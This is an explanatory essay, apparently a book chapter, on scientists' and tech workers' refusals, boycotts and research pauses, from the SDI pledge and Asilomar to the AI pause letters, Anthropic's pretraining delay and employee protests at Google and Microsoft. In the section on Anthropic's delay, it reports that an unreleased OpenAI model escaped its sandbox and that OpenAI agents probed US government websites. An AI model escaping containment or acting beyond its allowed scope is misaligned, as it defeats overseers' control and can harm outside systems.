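| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 70% |
| 1994 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 1995 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 88% |

SDI's funding more than doubled between 1985 and 1987, while the pledge was spreading, and kept growing until 1990. Congress did refuse part of each request, but it had already refused about a fifth of the 1985 request in the autumn of 1984, before the pledge existed. The refused share rose to a third for 1987, the first budget Congress settled after the organisers announced their totals in Washington. If the pledge caused that whole increase, it cost SDI about $450 million that year. That is surely an overestimate, because the 1987 request was also 30 per cent larger than the one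 before, and Congress would probably have cut a larger share of it anyway.

A comparison with the Pentagon's plans before Reagan's speech supports the same conclusion. Physics Today's *SDI*, from January 1987, puts those plans at $11.2 billion for the five years from 1985 to 1989. Under SDI the Pentagon expected to ask for $21.8 billion over the same period, and Congress gave it $14.7 billion. Missile defence therefore got $3.5 billion more than it would have had without Reagan's initiative, but about $7 billion less than the initiative called for. Opponents of all kinds share the credit for that $7 billion reduction.

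James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought in December 1986 that SDI was losing momentum for technical, strategic, fiscal and above all political reasons. Sensors could not tell warheads from decoys, and officials told senators that launching the system might take up to 2,000 space shuttle flights, when NASA hoped to reach 16 a year. Arms-control supporters worried about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited such defences, and Scribner wrote in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* that the administration's attempt to reinterpret the treaty had upset members of Congress. Deficits were squeezing the federal budget, and some of SDI's supporters lost their seats in November 1986.

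After 1990, changes in missile-defence funding had even less to do with physicists' signatures. The Soviet Union, whose missiles the shield was meant to stop, broke up in 1991, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed the SDI organisation and gave a smaller programme to a successor. Funding later recovered, and by 2002, when the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Congress was appropriating $7.8 billion a year for missile defence.

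Nadis, who sympathised with the boycott, asked in 1987 whether it had worked. A spokesman for SDI claimed it had "absolutely no impact" because the programme had a large and capable staff. But SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, had admitted a year earlier that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact", because he would have liked many of the signers to support the programme. The two answers are compatible if the spokesman meant the programme's staffing and Abrahamson meant its reputation. They also fit the numbers above and the change in the pledge's wording from withholding labour to withholding legitimacy.

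Congressional aides told Nadis that the boycott had helped, but they could not separate its effect from that of other scientific criticism. That criticism included a letter signed by more than 2,100 scientists and engineers from government and industrial laboratories, urging Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. The signers did not promise to turn down SDI work because, as one organiser, Pierre Hohenberg, explained, for laboratory staff that would have amounted to quitting. Aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI work and found nothing to justify officials' talk of "amazing" progress. In April 1987, after well over a year of work on the physics, an APS study concluded that it would take at least another decade of intensive research to find out whether lasers and other beam weapons could ever work.

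Insiders could therefore damage the programme with evidence that refusers did not have. Roy Woodruff, who had managed research on X-ray lasers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, gave up his post in October 1985 over colleagues' exaggerated claims to the White House, but he still supported the research. The signatures probably did most to persuade Congress that such critics were not a fringe. Abrahamson had described the opponents in late 1985 as a very few "diehards", which was no longer credible once more than half the professors in the leading physics departments had signed.

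### Pressure on colleagues

Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer and former head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, was deeply worried by the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) but opposed the campaign to boycott it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (February 1987), he pointed out that scientists' careers depend on their colleagues' judgement, which they accept because colleagues are supposed to judge the quality of their work. If colleagues also judge which causes are just, and press researchers to turn down particular sponsors, they use the same informal power for a political purpose.

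Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that the money was already political because an administration and Congress had decided to spend it on SDI, and that scientists were free to resist and to tell others so. This answers the charge that the campaigners brought politics into a neutral process, but it doesn't quite address Ruina's worry about how a junior researcher would feel when most of the department had signed.

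The Pentagon's pressure was cruder. Donald Hicks, its head of research, told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who were outspoken against the department's aims, even for basic research. According to Gary Marchant, writing in the same issue of Science for the People as Nadis, the colonel in charge of an army laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with opponents of SDI. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism. Scientists who signed therefore took some risk, although public protest seems to have weakened the threats that became known.

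Ruina's objection is stronger against a rule than against a pledge, because a rule also binds those who disagree. The American Mathematical Society partly avoided this problem by leaving individual mathematicians free to seek SDI money. According to Shulman, in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*, 57 per cent of voting members resolved that the society would not lend SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy" and that its representatives would not seek SDI money. At Tufts University, a large majority of the faculty voted in October 1985 that nobody should do SDI research on campus. The administration did not prohibit faculty research of any kind, so it declined to enforce the vote.

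Universities that restricted military work could still get round their own rules. Greg LeRoy, also in Science for the People, described research centres that American universities had set up a few streets or miles from campus. Rice University in Houston had a written policy against such work. One of its vice-presidents explained in 1986 that military projects went first to an off-campus centre, which kept the classified part and passed the rest to the university. LeRoy wrote that many of the professors and students who did this work did not know the Pentagon was paying for it.

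### Japan's Science Council

Japanese scientists have kept up an institutional refusal for much longer. The Science Council of Japan, the country's national academy, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war, and repeated this in 1967 after it emerged that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. In 2015 the defence ministry opened a fund for basic research with possible military uses. The council responded on 24 March 2017 with a statement that upheld its two earlier declarations. It objected that ministry officials would be too closely involved in the projects and asked universities to set up procedures for deciding whether an application was appropriate, but it did not forbid anyone to apply.

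The fund's early history allows a comparison with applicants the council does not speak for, mostly companies and public research institutes.

| Fiscal year | Fund's budget (billion yen) | University applications | Other applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 |
| 2017 | 11 | 22 | 82 |

The 2017 figures are better evidence of conscientious refusal than the fall in university applications from 58 to 22, which critics of military research sometimes cite. Most of that fall came in 2016, before the statement, and other applications fell just as steeply that year, so it probably had more to do with a first-year rush than with conscience. In 2017 the budget rose eighteenfold, and other applications almost quadrupled while those from universities stayed flat. If universities had responded as the others did, they would have submitted about 90 applications.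 That estimate is too high, because the new money paid for large projects that suited companies, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. University applications then dropped to 12 in 2018, and Hokkaido University withdrew from a project that the fund was already paying for.

The refusal affected who did the research more than whether it was done, since companies and institutes submitted more than enough proposals to use up the fund. The refusal also weakened over time. Universities made 11 applications in 2022, 23 in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 123 in 2025, twice as many as in the fund's first year. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed opinion about defence in Japan, and university laboratories were short of money. The council itself wrote to the government in 2022 that research could not simply be divided into military and civilian kinds. Under a law of June 2025, the council was to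 become a separate corporation instead of a state body in October 2026. Many members saw this as a threat to their independence, after the prime minister had refused in 2020 to appoint six of the council's nominees.

### German civil clauses

Nadis named an earlier West German protest as the closest parallel to the American boycott. In 1957 eighteen leading nuclear physicists publicly refused to take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons, and Nadis thought this "completely killed the program". That overstates the protest's effect, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make such weapons. The physicists were mainly opposing the government's wish to arm its forces with them, but German units later trained to use American warheads.

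Some German universities have since made this kind of refusal a rule by adopting a civil clause, a commitment in their statutes or a senate resolution to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about 70 institutions now have one. Most clauses are short and specify no penalties, and their effect depends heavily on who decides whether a sensor or a new material is civilian. In 2013 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that at least 22 German universities and research institutes, including the University of Bremen, had taken a total of more than $10 million from the Pentagon since 2000.

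That total is weak evidence of the clauses' effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing military contracts at the same universities before and after they adopted a clause, and with contracts at universities that never did. The published totals do not allow this comparison. Universities that adopt a clause also likely did little military work beforehand.

State governments have still treated civil clauses as real obstacles. North Rhine-Westphalia dropped its own legal commitment to peaceful research in 2019 but left universities free to keep theirs. Bavaria went further in July 2024 with a law that bans civil clauses and can oblige universities to work with the armed forces when national security requires it. Bavarian universities had hardly used such clauses, so the ban mostly prevents future refusals. In February 2025, opponents including the education union GEW asked the state's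 constitutional court to strike the law down, arguing in part that it violates academic freedom. Ruina's argument applies here too, because a state that forbids universities to refuse military work is also deciding for researchers what their institution may stand for. The federal coalition that took office in 2025 has promised to remove obstacles to joint civilian and military research. The clauses outside Bavaria have survived, but as in Japan, governments now favor military research at universities.

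### The boycott of KAIST

The shortest of these refusals concerned KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university, and received a written reply within hours. In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre for defence and artificial intelligence with Hanwha Systems, part of a group that made cluster munitions. The centre's announced projects included systems to help commanders make decisions, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and software for recognising and tracking objects.

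On 4 April more than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries published an open letter declaring a boycott of the whole of KAIST. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, a leader of the campaign against autonomous weapons, organised it, and the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning. They would not visit the university, host its staff or join its research projects until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They had already asked for this assurance privately and had not received it. On the same day, news broke of Google employees' protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

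The KAIST campaign was a boycott in the strict sense, with a target, a demand and a condition for ending it. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied at once that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would not conduct research "counter to human dignity", including research on weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh called off the boycott on 9 April, the day governments met in Geneva to discuss such weapons.

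The pressure worked because KAIST could not replace the signers. A university that competes for international standing needs the leading researchers in its field to be willing to visit, whereas SDI could always find another contractor. The demand was also easy to meet. KAIST did not have to close the centre, end its partnership with Hanwha or give up military research, and Shin maintained that it had never planned to build the weapons in question. If he was right, the boycott secured a promise from KAIST without changing its research.

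Shin's promise is public, but outsiders can check little of what has followed from it. The statement did not provide for inspections or a published list of projects, and it did not define meaningful human control. Software that recognises and tracks objects can help a human operator or guide a weapon that has none. Which of these it does may depend on a later product, and Hanwha, which had promised nothing, could build that product elsewhere.

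## Researchers who pause or withhold their own work

Unlike the researchers who boycotted KAIST to try to stop work in another laboratory, some researchers have paused their own experiments or withheld their own results. Most of them meant to return to the work once it was safer.

### How a pause works

An agreed pause, or moratorium, needs the consent of everyone who could do the work, or of someone who controls what they depend on, such as a funder or a journal. The terms must specify which experiments stop and what ends the pause, which may be a date or a condition such as new safety rules. A narrow list of experiments attracts more people because they give up less work.

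A defector gains whatever the others have given up. In basic science this is usually the credit for publishing first, but in wartime it may be a weapon, and in business it may be a market.

How long a pause delays a technology depends on who carries on. Suppose the leading group pauses for a time D, and the pause stops a share s of its progress. The nearest group that carries on is a time L behind. Then, roughly:

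**Delay = the smaller of s × D and L**

If a laboratory stops everything for six months while a rival two months behind keeps working, the technology arrives two months late, and the rival has it first. If every group stops, the gap between them no longer limits the delay. This calculation leaves out what people do with the time they gain, which is often the reason for pausing.

### Szilard and the secret of fission

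Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, saw early that fission might lead to a bomb. If a uranium nucleus released more than one neutron when it split, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was studying the same question, and suggested that physicists might have to keep such results out of the journals.

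Within weeks, Joliot's group in Paris and two groups at Columbia University in New York, one led by Szilard and the other by Enrico Fermi, had found the extra neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the Physical Review in mid-March and asked the editor to hold them. The Paris group published in Nature on 18 March. When Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf asked the French to withhold further results, they cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. Columbia had no lead over Paris, so withholding its papers could delay nothing unless Paris did the same. The Columbia papers came out in April.

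On 22 April the French team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. Two days later the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry about a possible nuclear explosive, and on 29 April officials in Berlin held their first meeting on uranium.

Secrecy took hold only in 1940, after the war had begun. Fermi had found that graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could help sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard got Columbia to keep the result unpublished. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded American journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee that could hold them back. Breit needed agreement from only a handful of editors, not from every physicist in the field as Szilard had. Government money and military classification soon made the arrangement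 compulsory.

Historians disagree about how much this secrecy hurt the German programme. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples were impure. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which they had to get from a single plant in Norway. Many popular accounts credit Szilard, since Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake. The historian Mark Walker points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had identified the problem of impurities, and that army officials chose heavy water because purifying graphite looked too expensive. Walker also argues that the Germans roughly kept pace with the Americans until the end of 1941. They fell behind after the army decided, early in 1942, that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. If Walker is right, secrecy contributed at most a little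 to the German failure.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission. He inferred from this that their governments were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but held off after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, several of whom had invented the new methods, asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would join DNA from tumour-causing or other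 animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments and to resume the rest, with stricter precautions for riskier work, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made these principles binding conditions of its grants.

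The rules changed the direction of the research more than the pause slowed it. In 1978 three American teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH rules restricted the cloning of natural human genes, so Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security military laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the experiment failed. A team from the company Genentech and the City of Hope research centre won the race by building the gene chemically, which the rules did not restrict in the same way. The third team, in San Francisco, had earlier used a carrier molecule before the NIH certified it, and destroyed the material. The NIH relaxed most of the rules from 1979 onwards, as no evidence of danger had appeared.

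### The flu pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. On 20 January 2012 both men and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the research.

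The signers kept the pause for a year, and none is known to have broken it. It covered only experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, so most flu research continued. Both teams published their existing results during the pause. The signers ended it in January 2013 for countries that had settled their rules, but American-funded researchers had to wait a little longer for a new review procedure.

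The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped paying for experiments that might make influenza or two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded researchers to stop too. In December 2017 it replaced the ban with case-by-case review, and both flu teams later got permission to resume. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, pending a stricter policy.

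### Editing genes that children inherit

CRISPR, a cheap method of changing DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to alter human embryos. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and there was broad public agreement, but nobody had the job of deciding when those conditions were met. The organisers avoided calling for a moratorium and allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue.

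In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. He had raised the money himself and, according to Chinese investigators, forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists knew something about the plan, but none warned of it publicly. He seems to have expected acclaim, but fellow scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

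In response to the breach, China made the practice a crime in 2021, and scientific bodies abroad restated their opposition. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other scientists, including Berg, called for a fixed-term moratorium of perhaps five years, and in May 2025 three societies for cell and gene therapy asked for one of ten years. Commercial interest has grown anyway. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing. It says it will not try to create a pregnancy until research shows the method is safe.

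### Which pauses held

| Case | Length | Who took part | Result | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few weeks | Columbia and some allies | Failed to hold back the results | Paris never joined |
| Fission results, 1940–45 | About five years | American and British physicists, through editors and governments | Effect on Germany disputed | Spies told Moscow |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Seven months | Nearly all laboratories able to do the work | Graded safety rules | None |
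| H5N1, 2012–13 | One year | 39 leading flu researchers | Review before funding | None |
| Heritable editing, since 2015 | No set end | Scientific bodies, then many governments | Most countries with rules on it forbid it | Three children born |

In both the recombinant DNA and H5N1 pauses, few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the most important ones depended on NIH funding. Anyone who broke the pause would have wanted to publish, which would have exposed the breach. Researchers were competing for scientific credit, which they could still hope to win after waiting a few months. He Jiankui, by contrast, did not depend on a shared funder, worked in private, and expected to become famous.

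These conditions usually occur together, so five cases cannot show which mattered most. Another possible explanation is that researchers find it easiest to pause work that few of them are eager to do right away, so the pauses that hold may also be the ones that change least. The seven-month pause on recombinant DNA research had little effect on the pace of biotechnology, although the resulting rules lasted for years.

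Mirror bacteria are a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in known organisms. All known life uses left-handed amino acids to make its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A bacterium with the opposite forms might evade immune systems and natural predators that recognise only the usual ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in Science that nobody should make one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders should not support the attempt. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

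The 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought they were at least a decade away and would take a large investment, so anyone who tried to make them anyway would need money that the main funders could refuse. Scientists discussed the danger at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, with another planned for Singapore in 2026, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 38 did not want to prevent that. But some of the same research would also bring a mirror cell closer, such as work on a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins.

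Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Most researchers who wanted to test it outdoors never agreed to stop, but others stopped them by refusing permission or support. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups objected to a Harvard balloon flight over northern Sweden. The flight would have only tested equipment and released nothing, but the Swedish Space Corporation called it off, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. That June the city council of Alameda, California, refused to let a University of Washington team spray sea salt from an old aircraft carrier, although the city's own consultants had found no measurable health risk. Since 2022 several hundred academics have also signed a call for governments to agree not to use the technology, to deny public money for developing it and to ban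 outdoor experiments.

Universities were easy to stop because they published their plans and asked for consent. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government, which announced a ban in response. The company continued in the United States. Stardust, an American-Israeli company that has kept its reflective particles secret while it seeks patents, raised $60 million in October 2025 and hoped to begin outdoor tests in 2026. Public research has also continued, and in May 2025 Britain's research agency ARIA announced £56.8 million for the field, including small outdoor experiments subject to local consultation. Opposition has blocked some experiments, but it may also have left more of the field to companies that disclose less, much as George's refusal would have left his job to a keener chemist.

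### The six-month pause that no laboratory took

AI has few leading developers, but otherwise it lacks most of what helped the biologists. The companies have no common funder, they train their models in private, and each expects to gain enormously from winning. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

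No leading laboratory paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he did not promise to wait. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival to GPT-4. Musk launched an AI company in July. The flu researchers who signed in 2012 were pausing their own experiments, including the two that caused the alarm, but most of the letter's signers had no large training run to stop. The letter got wide attention, but it is hard to identify any model that it delayed.

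### Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they did not promise to stop working themselves.

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after something had gone wrong. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The second pause came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest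 models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted higher standards for alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and for the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied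 by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because capabilities were advancing too fast for work on preventing risks to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believed it was possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

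Amodei also hopes that a company that acts responsibly will attract staff and customers and so push its rivals to do the same. He presented Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards rules that he wants Congress to make compulsory, including a limit on how quickly companies may use new models to build better ones. Anthropic's delay is not a moratorium, because no competitor agreed to one. It also looks more like caution than conscientious refusal, because the company seems willing to go ahead once the defects are fixed.

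Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, published its own estimate of the effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, and thought this estimate slightly too low.

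The figure comes from the group's modelling, presumably its AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The forecasters can run such a model with and without a policy under many different assumptions, then take the median difference in arrival dates. Postponing one pretraining run changes little because staff keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use what they have learned. By the formula above, two to three days out of 42 means the delay stopped only about 5 to 7 per cent of progress.

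The exact number deserves less trust than the reasoning. Three weeks earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the model's predictions had been badly off. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters worked out that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even their most aggressive forecast from that summer had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 per cent.

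As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued as AI took over more research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait has a larger estimated effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Using the group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, since researchers would meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

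Neither estimate accounts for how Anthropic uses the delay. More than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If they make the next model safer or its weights harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if it postpones nothing by more than a few days. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have helped.

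### Proving that a company has slowed down

According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic had earlier said that a wider pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the company's call was genuine. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed a slowdown that was "predictable" and "verifiable".

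To make a slowdown visible, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They admit that many jobs are hard to classify, since safety work can also make a model more capable.

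Anthropic published no such accounts with its announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outside evaluators may be able to find out, because Anthropic has begun to give them access similar to that of its employees.

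## Employees who object or resign

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* kept working for the companies they wanted to slow down. Employees can also refuse a particular task or resign. How much any of these actions influences a company depends on what it stands to lose.

A company has the most to lose when the objectors' skills are scarce, because it cannot replace them quickly. Employees also know things that journalists and regulators don't, and one leaked document can make an internal dispute public. Bad publicity then makes it harder to recruit, which matters a great deal to companies competing for the same small pool of researchers.

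Employees have less influence when jobs are hard to find, because staff are more afraid of dismissal and managers are less afraid of departures. If staff force their employer to drop a contract, a rival may pick it up. Small projects are also hard to stop, since the company needs only a handful of willing people. A customer who can use a product already on general sale doesn't need any engineer's agreement.

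### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to use machine learning to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, because its analysts could not watch all of it. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. The deal was small, about $15 million according to emails that leaked later, but Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Some executives saw the risk to the company's reputation. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google's cloud business, urged colleagues in one email to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

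Gizmodo made Google's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven public in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees, nearly 5 per cent of the workforce, eventually signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Gizmodo reported that she called the backlash terrible for the company, which is unusually direct evidence that the protest caused the decision. Google still worked on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019, so until then the refusal had changed only the company's plans.

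Pichai published AI principles on 7 June that committed Google not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He added that the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Staff had objected to one contract and obtained a broader rule, although Google's managers would interpret it and could repeal it.

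During the same months, nine engineers in the cloud business refused to build an "air gap", which keeps one customer's data physically apart from everyone else's and is required by the Pentagon for secret work. According to Bloomberg, Google postponed the feature after hearing their objections. In October, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the security certifications for parts of it. The missing air gap probably contributed to the lack of certifications. If so, nine engineers whose work was needed for the feature may have cost Google more business than the 4,000 signatures did. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019.

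Maven continued without Google. The main contractor, ECS Federal, kept its role, Microsoft and Amazon supplied some of the technology, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over much of the work. In February 2024 American forces used Maven to help choose targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to an official at the US military command for the region. Palantir won a $480 million Maven contract that May, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion. Nobody has shown that Google's departure delayed the project. Its main visible effect on Maven was to replace Google with a supplier that had made no pledge like Google's and had few doubts about the work.

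Google relaxed its limits on military work in practice before it formally ended them. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, and in December 2022 Google won a share of the contract that replaced it. By 2024 it was selling an air-gapped system cleared for top-secret work, so the nine engineers' refusal had held for a few years. That April Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A month later, about 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to stop working with military organisations, but it continued.

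On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledge about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. It is hard to name a contract other than JEDI that the pledge stopped, partly because companies rarely announce work they have turned down.

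By December 2025 the Pentagon was offering its staff Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, more than 100 Google employees who worked on AI asked for similar limits on Gemini, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human oversight. In April more than 600 staff asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work altogether. Almost immediately, news came out that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the model is not intended for the two uses staff had named in February, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations, which would leave staff without the enforceable limit they wanted.

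About 0.3 per cent of the workforce signed the April letter, compared with nearly 5 per cent in 2018. Fewer people may have objected, or more may have been afraid to say so after the dismissals of 2024 and years of layoffs across the industry. Refusing to work on weapons no longer removes much labour from a military project when the customer wants the same model as everybody else. Maven needed engineers to build a tool for drone footage, whereas Gemini already existed and a few people could connect it to a military network.

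### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft employees and reporters both contributed to a narrower restriction in 2025. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, had campaigned since 2024 against the company's work for the Israeli military. The group circulated petitions, held a vigil and interrupted executives' speeches, and Microsoft dismissed several members. In May 2025 the company said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

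On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a new review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry because Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

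The order of events suggests that the Guardian's article, more than the employee protests, was the immediate cause of the restriction. More than a year of protest had led to a review that cleared the company, whereas the article led to a restriction within eight weeks. Smith also thanked the Guardian, saying that Microsoft could not look into its customers' stored data and that the reporters had known things it did not. The best-known protests, an encampment at headquarters and a sit-in at Smith's office, took place after the new review had begun, so they cannot have caused it, but they may have made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter.

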